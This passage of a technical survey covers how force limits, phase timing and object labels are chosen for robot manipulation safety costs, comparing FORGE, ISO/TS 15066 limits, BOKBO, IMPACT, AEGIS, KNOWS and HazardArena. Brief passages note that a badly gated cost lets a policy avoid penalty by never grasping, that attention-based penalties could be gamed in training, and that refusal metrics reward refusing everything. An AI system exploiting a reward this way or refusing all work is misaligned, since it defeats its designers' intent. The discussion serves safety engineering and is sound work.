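Even with sensible force bands, the cost is wrong if the phase changes too early or too late. SafeManip counts an object as grasped only after at least two finger bodies have touched it, with the fingers closed past a set point, for five frames. If a designer used that signal to switch from the approach band to the grasp band, two fingers pressing with 8 N each would add 80 to the cost over those five frames, even if the grasp was good. The cost would penalize the first necessary contact in every grasp,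 and the policy could avoid the penalty by never grasping.

Switching limits based on distance instead, for example when the gripper comes within 5 cm of the mug, removes that penalty. But the looser grasp limit then applies while the hand is still moving fast, so the gripper can hit the mug with 14 N without penalty. Similarly, if the release band still applies while the arm withdraws, the arm can knock the mug with 14 N without penalty.

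One remedy is to compute the cost after the run, when the program can mark the grasp as starting at the finger contact that led to it. Another is to give the first touch its own narrow band, similar to the landing penalty in wiping. Both add work but seem safer than widening the approach band until the false penalties disappear.

Flickering contact readings cause a different error. During a steady grasp, the simulator may report no contact for a frame even though the object never leaves the gripper. A gate with no wait would end the transport stage and restart it, and the lower force limit would add a penalty for a grip that never failed. Huang and colleagues based their five-frame wait on recordings of object stability, in which noise lasted one or two frames and every real stable period lasted at least seven.

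The five-frame wait lasts a quarter of a second, long enough for a dropped mug to fall about 30 cm. The first of the two grasp rules therefore uses the unfiltered contact signal to decide when a hold has ended.

The largest timing error is to turn a rule off for the whole run because one phase needs an exemption. SafeVLA-Bench does this with its bystander limit in some of the four LIBERO tasks that combine two mechanisms. Fan and colleagues accept the missed violations to avoid false alarms, but a gate like the one they use for transport could fix this by applying the bystander limit only while the robot is carrying something.

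### FORGE: the allowed force as an input

Noseworthy and colleagues trained a robot to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts when its estimate of a part's position could be off by up to 5 mm. The robot has to feel its way, so contact during the search is required, but pressing too hard makes the parts slip in the gripper. Their method, FORGE, gives the policy the highest allowed force, $F_{\text{th}}$, as an input along with its sensor readings. During training in simulation, the program subtracts

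$$\beta\,\max\big(0,\;\lVert F\rVert-F_{\text{th}}\big)$$

from the reward, where $F$ is the contact force at the robot's hand and $\beta$ sets the weight. This is the upper half of the band formula, with one limit for the whole task. The program varies the limit from run to run, so an operator can later change it without retraining the policy. It also varies friction, mass and controller settings, to prepare the policy for real hardware.

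On a real arm, each version attempted each task 45 times. The version without the force penalty still sensed force and was tested at two controller settings. The baseline had no force sensing, no force penalty and no variation in the physics.

| Task | FORGE | Without the force penalty | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 84% | 64% and 71% | 64% |
| Gear | 98% | 82% and 73% | 69% |
| Nut | 69% | nut always slipped out | 40% |

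The middle column is a more informative comparison than the baseline, which differs from FORGE in several ways at once. It suggests that the penalty made the robot more successful as well as gentler. The mean force on the peg task was 5.5 N with FORGE and 11.8 N with the baseline. But *IndustReal*, an earlier method that does not sense force, succeeded on 82% of the peg trials, so FORGE's advantage in success rate on that task is small.

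Penalizing force during training does not cap the force a policy applies afterwards. Noseworthy and colleagues ran a separate peg test with a limit of 7.5 N and judged the policy by its mean force in each trial. The peak force in the main peg trials averaged 12.8 N, so the force seems likely to exceed such a limit briefly.

Their last single-part test, closing a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 N to click shut, shows why one force limit is not enough. The robot started with a limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt until the policy predicted success. It closed the buckle in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 N. When they allowed a high force from the start and varied the starting position more widely, only six of ten attempts succeeded. They attributed the drop to an unstable grasp that let the part slip. They think the robot should use low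 force until the buckle lines up with its socket, and then push hard. In the band formula, that means a low $F_{\text{high}}$ for alignment and a higher one for insertion.

### CompliantVLA-adaptor: stiffness that follows the phase

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phase to change how the arm moves, without adding a cost term to training. Its controller makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the VLA model's commanded position. If that position is 3 cm inside a wall, a spring of 1,000 N/m presses with 30 N, and one of 400 N/m with 12 N. Lowering the stiffness therefore limits the force that a wrong position command can cause.

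A vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini in this example, receives two camera images, the instruction and the force readings. It classifies the phase as free motion, approaching, contact or retreat, then outputs a suggested stiffness for each direction, highest in free motion and lowest in contact. The prompt also specifies lower stiffness along the direction of movement than across it, to keep parts aligned. The model updates these values about every half second. A faster loop, running 1,000 times a second, can reduce the stiffness to as little as a fifth of the suggested value when the force gets too high.

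Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptor with three VLA models on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and opening drawers. A run failed if the force exceeded 30 N in three consecutive readings, so a single violent spike would not end it. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the best result on any task rose from 54% to 76%. The relative improvement is large, but more than four in five runs still failed. The comparison replaces the original controller and adds the vision-language model in one step, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of recognising the phase.

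On a real arm, the adaptor kept forces within the limit while the robot pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard. It used a stiffness of 800 to 1,000 for the box and 400 to 600 for the board. Pushing and wiping both belong to the "contact" phase, so the phase alone could not determine the stiffness. The values of a force band likewise have to depend on the task and the object as well as the phase.

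The half-second update is also an example of late switching in practice. An arm moving at 20 cm a second travels 10 cm between updates, so it can hit something while it still has the high stiffness meant for free motion. Zhang and colleagues rely on the fast loop to handle such unexpected contact, but it can soften the arm only after the force has begun to rise.

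## Choosing the force limits

The force bands for the mug used invented numbers, but a designer with a real task needs a source for the limits. Published limits come from safety standards, demonstrations of the task, rules of thumb and studies of contact with people. They range from 30 N to more than 300 N, and the choice can determine whether most of a policy's runs count as safe.

### Limits written for people

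The 200 N ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work next to people. Fan and colleagues require every threshold to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, not from the behaviour of the policies under test, so nobody can adjust a limit until a particular policy passes.

According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the specification's limits draw on a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people on 29 regions of the body to find where pain begins. The limits differ by body region, which may be why Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, gives the suggested maximum as 140 N rather than 200 N.

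Pain thresholds have little to do with how much force furniture and other objects can withstand. A force of 200 N is about the weight of 20 kg, which a kitchen counter can support but which may break a wine glass. Fan and colleagues call their limit a stand-in for use in simulation and acknowledge they did not calibrate it for particular objects. They also define a stricter 50 N limit for fragile held objects, but don't use it in their main results. The specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO suggests its principles can be useful elsewhere.

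A designer who copies only the force limit also leaves out much of what the specification requires. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains that pressure is limited as well as force, and that a robot fails if it exceeds either limit. A 100 N push exerts a pressure of 5 N/cm² through a 20 cm² pad, but 200 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² corner. The simulators' contact records include force but not area, so a cost based on them treats the pad and the corner the same.

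The measured force also depends on the method of measurement. DGUV has engineers press the robot against a device with a spring that imitates the body part, and filter out frequencies above 100 Hz. The spring for a hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so it compresses by 2.7 mm at 200 N. A simulated gripper that hits a rigid table has no such spring, so the same movement can produce a much higher peak force.

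The specification also distinguishes clamping, where the body part can't get away, from a brief bump, for which it allows up to twice the force. Fan and colleagues use that factor of two to mark 400 N as a severe violation. They don't permit brief bumps between 200 and 400 N, so their limit for bumps is stricter than the specification's.

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, both say the standard now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, although ISO (2025) still presents the older document as a complement to it. The merger doesn't make the limits any more suitable for objects, because the contact clause in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is about risks to operators from the robot's moving parts.

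The limits for people are also still under discussion. ISO's draft report *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) proposes limits on force, pressure and energy for contact between machines and people, but ISO referred it back to committee instead of publishing it. A designer who borrows a number from these documents should note the edition, body region and kind of contact it came from.

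### Limits taken from demonstrations

A limit can also come from recordings of the task itself. *BOKBO* (2026) describes a method that lets a VLA policy decline to act when all its candidate actions look unsafe. The method requires a definition of "unsafe". Singh, Happi and colleagues tested it on simulated LIBERO tasks in which a robot picks up groceries. With a limit of 50 N for every task, the violation rate was 45%, and even the expert demonstrations broke the limit in 92% of the butter runs and 22% of the tomato sauce runs.

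They replaced it with a limit for each task:

$$F_{\text{limit}}=\max\big(50\ \text{N},\;p_{99}+10\ \text{N}\big).$$

To find $p_{99}$, they replayed 50 demonstrations of the task in the simulator, recorded the highest contact force in each, and took the 99th percentile of those peaks. For butter it was 250 N, so the limit is 260 N. For tomato sauce it was 71 N, so the limit is 81 N. For cream cheese it was 28 N, which would give a limit of 38 N, so the 50 N minimum applies.

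The overall violation rate fell to 8.6%. The unweighted average of the ten listed task rates is 4.9%, so the overall figure presumably gives some tasks more weight. The main advantage of this approach is that the cost rarely penalizes a run that resembles a demonstration. It also doesn't require knowing what the objects are made of.

However, the limit also allows any unnecessary force the demonstrators used. Moving a packet of butter can't require 260 N, which is about the weight of 26 kg. Perhaps the demonstrators drove the gripper into the table, or the simulator exaggerated the contact. Either way, a policy can now use that much force without penalty. With only 50 demonstrations, the 99th percentile as usually calculated falls between the two highest peaks, so two bad recordings can set the limit for the whole task.

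The limit also covers every contact in the task, because the program records the highest force anywhere in the scene. A robot fetching butter could hit a ketchup bottle with 250 N and stay within the limit, but the same blow would be a violation in the ketchup task, where the limit is 99 N.

Singh and colleagues recommend at least 25 demonstrations per task. The ketchup percentile fell from 112 N with five demonstrations to 89 N with fifty, and the other tasks show the same pattern. This is odd, because a percentile so close to the maximum would normally rise with more recordings. They also compared margins of 5, 10 and 20 N, and their bound on unsafe actions held in 79%, 86% and 85% of test splits, respectively. This is a reason to prefer 10 N for their method, but it isn't evidence that harm begins 10 N above the roughest demonstrations.

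They list separate percentiles for a second policy, π0-FAST, whose butter limit is 323 N, and attribute the differences to the way that policy moves. If the percentiles reflect the policy's behaviour, a rougher policy gets a looser limit, which Fan and colleagues' rule about sources is meant to prevent. All these forces come from simulation, and Singh and colleagues regard their transfer to real robots as an open question.

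Demonstrations are better evidence of how much force people use than of how much force causes harm. They are still useful for checking a limit from another source. If careful demonstrations repeatedly exceed the limit, either it is too low for the task or the demonstrators are too rough, and someone should watch the recordings to find out which.

### One number for every task

The simplest choice is a fixed limit, such as the 30 N that Zhang and colleagues used for all eight simulated tasks in their tests of CompliantVLA-adaptor. They based it on "typical safe interaction forces" without naming a source.

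A fixed limit is easy to state and to apply equally to every policy, but this one was very strict. With their original controllers, the VLA models never exceeded 54% success on any task, and some tasks always failed. Without a force cutoff, Fan and colleagues measured average success rates on LIBERO of 93.9% for π0 and 97.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, two of the same models. The tasks and set-ups differ, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap, but Zhang and colleagues also note that their baselines did worse than in the original papers once excessive force counted as failure.

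The demonstrations in *BOKBO* support the same conclusion. For nine of the ten grocery items, the 99th percentile of the demonstrators' peak force was above 30 N. The comparison is only rough, because Singh and colleagues took the highest force at any contact, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a simulated sensor at the wrist. When two fingers squeeze an object from opposite sides, their forces largely cancel at the wrist. A grip of 100 N could therefore stay within a 30 N wrist limit but exceed a 30 N limit on each contact pair.

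The program also has to combine the forces the sensor measures in three directions. Zhang and colleagues describe monitoring each one. If the program compares each separately with 30 N, a diagonal push of 29 N in every direction passes, although its total force is about 50 N. Zhang and colleagues also end a run after three consecutive readings above the limit. That rule needs a sampling rate, because three readings take 3 milliseconds at 1,000 readings a second and 150 milliseconds at 20.

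### Contact with a person's hand

A limit based on human comfort makes more sense when the robot touches a person. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu et al., 2025) trains an arm to pick small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly do this without touching the hand, so the contact is part of the task. The limit is set at 50 N, which the paper cites from earlier research as the point where discomfort begins.

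Their reward has four parts: reaching the object, touching gently, moving smoothly, and slowing down near the hand. For the gentle-touch part they write one formula for forces below the limit and another for forces above it, but both simplify to

$$r_{\text{safety}}=F_{\tau}-F_N,$$

where $F_{\tau}$ is the limit and $F_N$ is the force on the hand. In the final version this part has a weight of 2, so a touch of 10 N earns 80 points and a touch of 60 N loses 20. Reaching the object earns 500, which means that even the 60 N touch is well worth making.

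Changing the limit to 30 N would subtract 40 points from both touches and leave the difference between them at 100. The incentive to use less force is therefore the same whatever the limit is, and the 50 N limit mainly determines what counts as a violation afterwards. This may be why the trained policy's average force in simulation was 9.9 N, far below the limit.

A policy trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated runs. Adding the force term lowered that to 13%, and the full gentle-touch reward lowered it to 0.2%. With the full reward, the policy succeeded in about 87% of runs, compared with 33% for constrained policy optimization and 56% for another method that trains under a cost limit. That other method also exceeded 50 N in only 0.2% of runs, so the full reward's advantage over it was in completing the task and moving smoothly.

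For the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules. At their assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this limits its speed to 0.8 m/s. Twelve people took part in 360 trials with five objects. The force on the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them.

They argue that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 N, but the force also depends on how much the hand gives way. If all 0.30 joules went into the 75 N/mm spring that DGUV uses for a hand, the peak would be

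$$F=\sqrt{2Ek}=\sqrt{2\times0.30\times75{,}000}\approx 212\ \text{N}.$$

To stay below 50 N against that spring, the energy must be under 0.017 joules. A hand held out in the air moves when something bumps it, so the real peak would be lower, but a hand resting on a table behaves more like the spring. The low forces in the trials probably came more from the slow approach the policy had learned and from the participants, whom Mulkana and colleagues had told to be cautious. Some participants also adjusted their hands to help the robot, which came within 1 cm of its goal in only half of a separate set of reaching tests.

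The trials are good evidence that a robot can do this job with less than 10 N. They provide little evidence on whether 50 N is the right limit, because no participant experienced a force close to that, and Mulkana and colleagues leave participants' own ratings of comfort to future work. They expect comfort to depend on the duration and area of contact as well as its force.

### How much the number changes the result

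Fan and colleagues rescored their recorded runs with different force limits, so the robots' behaviour was identical each time. They kept the other rules the same.

| Force limit | Safe runs, LIBERO | Safe runs, RoboCasa-365 | Successes that broke a rule, LIBERO | Successes that broke a rule, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% | 19.6% | 45.9% |
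| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 10.5% | 25.5% |

On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, the share of safe runs almost triples between the strictest force limit and the loosest, so the choice of limit determines whether these policies appear usually unsafe or usually safe.

The other limits matter much less. Doubling the distance a bystander object may move, from 5 to 10 mm, raises the safe share by 2.2 percentage points on LIBERO and 0.1 on RoboCasa-365. Doubling the permitted tilt raises it by 1.0 points on LIBERO and 3.9 on RoboCasa-365. Doubling the joint-torque limit changes nothing, because no run came near it.

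A benchmark could still be useful if the limit shifted every policy's score without changing their order. Fan and colleagues conclude that the order is largely stable under moderate changes. Their average rank correlation is 0.84, where 1 means that two orderings match and 0 means that they are unrelated. But that average includes many comparisons in which the new limit changed no scores. For safety rates, the correlation is 0.55 when the force limit is changed to 100 N and 0.68 when it is changed to 500 N. At 500 N, the single safest policy changed in all five sets of tasks, counting a new tie for first place as a change. The force limit therefore affects which policy looks safest, as well as how safe each policy looks.

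Duration matters about as much. Counting a violation only when the force stays above the limit for at least two steps removes 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Among the LIBERO policies that succeed more than 90% of the time, this lowers the share of unsafe runs from 18–28% to 10–22%. On RoboCasa-365, it lowers the share of successes that broke a rule from 38–56% to 26–46%, depending on the policy.

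Some of the violations that a waiting period removes may be real blows, so it should not apply to the hardest impacts. The specification's distinction between clamping and bumping suggests penalizing a force above 200 N only if it lasts for two steps, but penalizing any force above 400 N immediately. Those numbers come from tests on people, so for objects they are at best a starting point until somebody measures what damages the object.

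### A rule without a defensible threshold

Fan and colleagues also built a rule, which they decided not to score, to limit the torque (twisting force) that contact puts on any part of the robot. They wanted to detect prying, such as levering at the front of a drawer or wedging the gripper under a fixture, which can strain the arm without a large direct push.

The simulator had already recorded the torque for the LIBERO runs, and adding the rule took about 35 lines of code and data. Scoring 600 old runs with the new rule and all the existing ones took 1.3 seconds. The new rule flagged between 4.0% and 6.5% of runs, depending on the policy, and the existing rules had missed most of these.

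The proposed 87 N·m limit on contact torque comes from the robot's datasheet, where it is the most torque that each of the arm's first four joints can take. The benchmark sensibly uses it as a joint limit. But the torque from a contact on the gripper or forearm is a different quantity, and Fan and colleagues found no defensible reason to give it the same limit. They kept the rule as a candidate but left it out of every safety score. The benchmark also borrows its 200 N ceiling from contact with people and applies it to furniture, yet this ceiling determines more of the results than any other limit.

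## Marking fragile and forbidden objects

The 200 N ceiling is the same for a wine glass and a kitchen counter. A cost that distinguishes between them needs semantic tags, which are labels on objects that change the penalty for contact. SafeVLA-Bench's tags switch whole rules on or off for a task, whereas a semantic tag changes the cost only for the object it labels.

### What a tag changes

A tag can forbid a contact pair, lower its force limit or raise its penalty, the amount the cost function adds for each newton over the limit. A ban makes sense for a hot stove, or for a wine glass that the robot has no reason to touch. A cardboard box that slides under a gentle push but crumples under a hard one needs a lower limit. A higher penalty on one of two sturdy objects can steer the arm towards the other, but it doesn't rule out contact, because the reward for finishing the task may still outweigh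 the penalty.

All three fit into the formula for a force band if its limits depend on the object $o$ as well as the phase $p$:

$$c_t=w_o\max\big(0,\;F_t-F_{\text{high}}(p,o)\big)+\max\big(0,\;F_{\text{low}}(p,o)-F_t\big).$$

Here $w_o$ is the penalty weight. If the limit is 5 N and $w_o$ is 1, a push of 8 N adds 3 to the cost. Raising $w_o$ to 10 increases the added cost to 30. Also banning contact, which sets both limits to zero, increases it to 80.

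A simple tag fails when the fragile object is also the target. Suppose the robot has to carry a paper cup of coffee. If "fragile" means "do not touch", the cost penalizes every grasp, and the lowest-cost policy is to leave the cup on the counter. If the program ignores the tag because the cup is the target, the cost includes no penalty for crushing it.

The cup needs a low, narrow force band. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, holding a 300-gram cup takes about 5 N per finger, and accelerating it upwards at 2 m/s² takes about 6 N. If the cup buckles at 8 N, the band for transport is 6 to 8 N. The tag lowers only the upper limit, because weight and friction determine the lower one. If the cup buckled at 4 N, any grip strong enough to hold it would crush it, and the engineer would have to change the gripper, perhaps by adding rubber pads, instead of the cost function.

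It therefore helps to store each object's role and contact tolerance separately. The role, such as target or bystander, depends on the task and can change during a run. The tolerance depends mostly on the object's material and contents. Many errors occur when a system stores only one of the two or lets the role overwrite the tolerance.

Some objects also need different tags for different parts, like a knife that the robot should hold by the handle. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, includes tasks that require VLA models to grasp objects by their safe parts. The best of eight models succeeded in 78.7% of runs when the objects were in their usual positions, but in 35.3% when they were turned in ways that the training data did not include. Runs can fail for other reasons too, but the drop suggests that a policy cannot be relied on to find the handle by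 itself.

### Rules about properties instead of names

Tags can come from an ontology, an organized catalogue of things and their properties. Huang and colleagues built one called ManipVerse for SafeManip, so that a rule can refer to anything "fragile" or "microwavable" instead of listing objects by name. It covers 262 entities, made up of 220 object categories and 42 fixture classes. Each entity is linked to about six of the 60 properties on average, for a total of 1,569 links.

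ManipVerse classifies each entity in four trees: what kind of thing it is, what hazards it carries, what one can do with it, and what role it plays in a scene. Meat, for example, sits below food in the first tree. Some properties come from the simulator's data, and others from fixed rules, such as one that labels uncooked meat "raw". A language model helped suggest the rest, which the researchers checked against real settings.

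Each property describes a single entity, but a rule can combine several properties. For example, one rule forbids running a heated fixture with anything non-cookable inside, and it applies to every fixture and object with those properties. Writing a separate rule for each pair of named entities would be impractical, since 262 entities form more than 34,000 pairs.

Properties also let a cost penalize contact that is harmful at any force. SafeManip counts a violation if the gripper touches raw meat and then a clean bowl without being sanitized in between. In effect, touching the meat tags the gripper as contaminated. A force limit would miss this violation because even the lightest touch can contaminate the bowl.

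An ontology is easy to inspect because an engineer who finds an unexpected penalty can look up the property behind it. But an egg and a wine glass may both be tagged "fragile" even though they break at different forces, so someone still has to choose a force limit for each. ManipVerse also relies on the simulator to identify every object. Huang and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to recognize objects with its own sensors and would sometimes misidentify them.

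### Ratings from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can rate objects that nobody has catalogued. In IMPACT, Ling and colleagues gave GPT-4o the objects' names, some general principles about contact, and a picture in which another program had outlined and numbered the objects. GPT-4o then rated each object.

The toy bear's rating of 3 doesn't tell the planner which way to push it. Pushed to the left, the bear may slide across an empty table, and pushed to the right, it may topple a wine glass. IMPACT therefore estimates such knock-on contact before the arm moves. For each point on the edge of an object rated 5 or lower, the program samples pushes of different lengths, at angles up to 25° either side of straight in. It works out where each push would leave the object, then gives the outcome a safety score $u_i$:

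| What the pushed object hits | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| An object rated 5 or lower | 0.6 |
| An object rated 6 or higher | 0.1 |
| The target | 0.025 |

The program averages these scores, with a greater weight $l_i$ for the likelier pushes, and blends the result with the object's rating $M$:

$$f_s=\frac{\sum_i l_i u_i}{\sum_i l_i},\qquad M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)(10-10f_s).$$

The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the rating counts. With $\alpha=0.5$ (chosen for illustration), pushing the bear costs 1.5 from a side where all sampled pushes are safe and 6 from a side where they all send it into the wine glass. The planner can choose the safe side, or a path around the bear if that has a lower cost.

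IMPACT's lead over the collision-free planners comes from several changes. Ling and colleagues ran other versions with the same search method, A*, which help separate the effects of those changes.

| Version of the A* planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No pushing | 15.75% |
| Pushing allowed, every object rated 0 | 65.00% |
| GPT-4o's ratings, no analysis of push direction | 57.50% |
| Ratings and push direction (IMPACT) | 73.75% |

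Most of the gain comes from allowing the arm to push at all. Using GPT-4o's ratings instead of rating everything 0 adds almost 9 percentage points, and analyzing push direction adds about 16. The direction of a push may therefore matter more than the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4, which is useful to know before working on improving the ratings.

The test of success was also fairly lenient. It set no limit on force, and a run could succeed even if the objects marked as unsafe moved by up to 10 cm, which is a long way for a wine glass. For the other objects, the test added up GPT-4o's ratings of whatever the robot hit, so an object that the model had wrongly rated as harmless would add little to the total. In practice, IMPACT moved the marked objects by 2.5 cm on average. The collision-free planner with the highest success rate moved them by 6.5 cm, because the arm could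 not always follow the planned path.

On a real arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61% of trials across ten cluttered scenes. Ling and colleagues compared it with LAPP, an earlier planner that takes written permissions such as "can collide with toys". LAPP succeeded in 49% of trials with objects from its training images and 40% with new ones, although only two scenes had new objects. IMPACT's failures included getting stuck on a toy bear, hitting a bottle while turning the gripper, and acting on ratings that people disagreed with. IMPACT also plans the whole path before moving, so it cannot react if a pushed object slides the wrong way.

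Ling and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of videos without saying which method produced each one. In one comparison of 20 pairs, more people preferred the planner with ratings in 11 pairs, more preferred the collision-free version in 6, and there was no preference in 3. People also tended to prefer IMPACT to LAPP on the real arm. These preferences modestly support the ratings, but they reflect how the movements looked, not whether they would have damaged anything.

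IMPACT does not solve the problem of the fragile target, because Ling and colleagues leave grasping out of their definition of contact. A rating of −1 replaces the target's contact tolerance, so a wine glass rated 8 as an obstacle becomes −1 when the robot has to fetch it, and the planner no longer has the information that the glass needs a gentle grip. A cost based on these ratings should keep the 8 and record separately that the glass is the target.

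The mobile-robot planner in *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* uses a simpler label, touchable or not. In the paper's results, every obstacle that GPT-5 labelled as movable was movable, and its overall accuracy was 90%. The other three models, Gemini 2.5, Qwen-VL and Llama 4, were wrong about roughly one in four of the obstacles they labelled as movable. If such errors were independent, a robot that pushed three objects using labels from one of these models would have only a 42% chance of pushing only movable ones.

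The planner can correct some of these mistakes. If the robot pushes an obstacle and it doesn't move, the program relabels it as untouchable, backs the robot up and plans another route. This works for a heavy cabinet mistaken for an empty box, but not for a vase, which moves easily and then breaks.

### Finding the target in the policy's attention

Ratings are slow to compute, so robots often use labels from the start of the run. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to name the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". Other programs locate the obstacle and fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A filter between the VLA policy and the arm then adjusts each movement as little as possible to keep the gripper away from that ellipsoid. The filter imposes a hard limit instead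 of a cost, but it needs the same label.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an added obstacle in each scene. The policy alone, π0.5, avoided all collisions in 17.1% of runs, and AEGIS raised that to 68.9%. When the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the figure from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% with full movement and from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path. Success fell only on the long tasks with full movement, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

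*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS, which identifies the target and treats every other movable object as an obstacle, whereas naming one obstacle leaves all other objects unprotected. KNOWS finds the target using one of the VLA model's many attention heads, small components that weigh how much each patch of the camera image should influence the next movement. To choose the head, Park and colleagues recorded all of them in π0.5 during four runs and picked the one that focused most strongly on the object the robot should approach next.

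At each step, KNOWS adds up how much of this head's attention has fallen on each object over the last few frames, then divides by the object's area in the image so that a large or nearby object can't score highest just by covering more patches. If the top object leads by a set margin, KNOWS treats it as the target; otherwise, it treats everything as an obstacle. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49, just within the 50 milliseconds between movements.

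Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter designed like AEGIS, which places one obstacle at the start and never updates it. They gave this fixed filter the obstacle's true position from the simulator, so it made no perception errors. They also added scenes in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the results were:

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Safe successes, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe successes, moving obstacle |
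|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With a still obstacle, KNOWS does only slightly worse than the fixed filter, even though the fixed filter has perfect information. Once the obstacle moves, the fixed filter keeps the gripper away from the wrong place, so it is hardly better than no filter.

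The table also allows a rough comparison with AEGIS, because the policy without a filter avoided collisions about equally often in both studies (17.7% and 17.1% of runs). The fixed filter with perfect information raised this to 79.2%, and AEGIS raised it to 68.9%. Some of that 10-point gap may come from naming or locating the obstacle wrongly, which Hu and colleagues list among the main causes of the remaining collisions. The filters also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a plausible estimate of the effect of perception errors. Neither AEGIS nor KNOWS protects objects from the robot's forearm or elbow.

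KNOWS identifies an object's role but not how much contact it can tolerate. It steers the gripper around a tea towel as carefully as around a wine glass, and it removes all protection from the target. It takes the target to be the object the policy is heading for, which may not be the one in the instruction. Cui and colleagues found that VLA models often make a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object when several look alike. If the policy reaches for the wrong bowl, KNOWS will probably treat that bowl as the target and let the gripper close on it.

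Taking the target from the task definition is therefore safer for a training cost. Otherwise the policy's attention would help determine its penalties, and training might reward the policy for attending to whatever it was about to hit.

### Labels that depend on context

Labeling each object correctly can still miss hazards that come from putting two objects together. For example, a power bank that is harmless on a tray becomes dangerous on a hot cooktop. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore build pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement, where only one is dangerous, instead of labeling objects as safe or unsafe in themselves. The Libero-Harm test set in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) similarly includes many hazards that arise only when harmless objects or actions are combined.

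Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to check whether the robot should carry out each instruction. The table shows how often the model correctly flagged dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged safe ones.

| Type of hazard | Dangerous scenes caught | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
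| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The property result is the most worrying for a contact cost, because that category covers damage to belongings. It also covers losing them, as when a robot throws a ring in the bin, so the model may have missed lost valuables rather than breakages. The model judged whole instructions, not individual touches, on a small number of scenes. Still, it averaged 77% while failing completely in one category, so a designer should check a labelling model separately on each kind of object the cost has to protect.

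The instruction mattered more than the image for catching dangerous scenes. The same model caught 92% of them with the text alone and 24% with the image alone. However, it raised more false alarms with the text alone than with both (25% compared with 14%). IMPACT's prompt contains an image and a list of objects but little about the task, so the method may miss hazards that depend on what the robot is about to do with an object.

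Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested whether two models for robots would refuse dangerous instructions. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those that required it to predict a physical hazard, and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The figures cover only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

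Robot policies don't supply the missing judgement. Chen and colleagues trained π0 on safe tasks only, then tested it on a real arm with harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut completion of the dangerous tasks to 0.4% without reducing completion of the safe ones. In simulation, though, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of scenes with nearly identical images and instructions, such as handing different objects to a baby. In those cases a tag has to depend on both objects, as it does in ManipVerse's rules about combinations.

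Context can also change the tolerance of a single object. At the friction coefficient used above, holding an empty 150-gram wine glass still takes about 2.5 N per finger. With 150 ml of wine in it, the glass needs about 5 N and can spill. A band set for the empty glass might let the full one slip, and a band set for the full glass allows more squeezing than the empty one needs. A camera can show wine in a clear glass but not coffee in a steel mug, so the program may have to start with a cautious estimate and adjust the lower limit once the robot has measured the weight.

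A robot that mistakes a wine glass for something sturdy may break it, whereas one that mistakes a tea towel for something fragile only takes a longer path. That is a good reason to protect an object when its label is uncertain, as KNOWS does. But the rule can't apply to the target, because, as Hu and colleagues warn, treating necessary objects as obstacles prevents the robot from completing its task.

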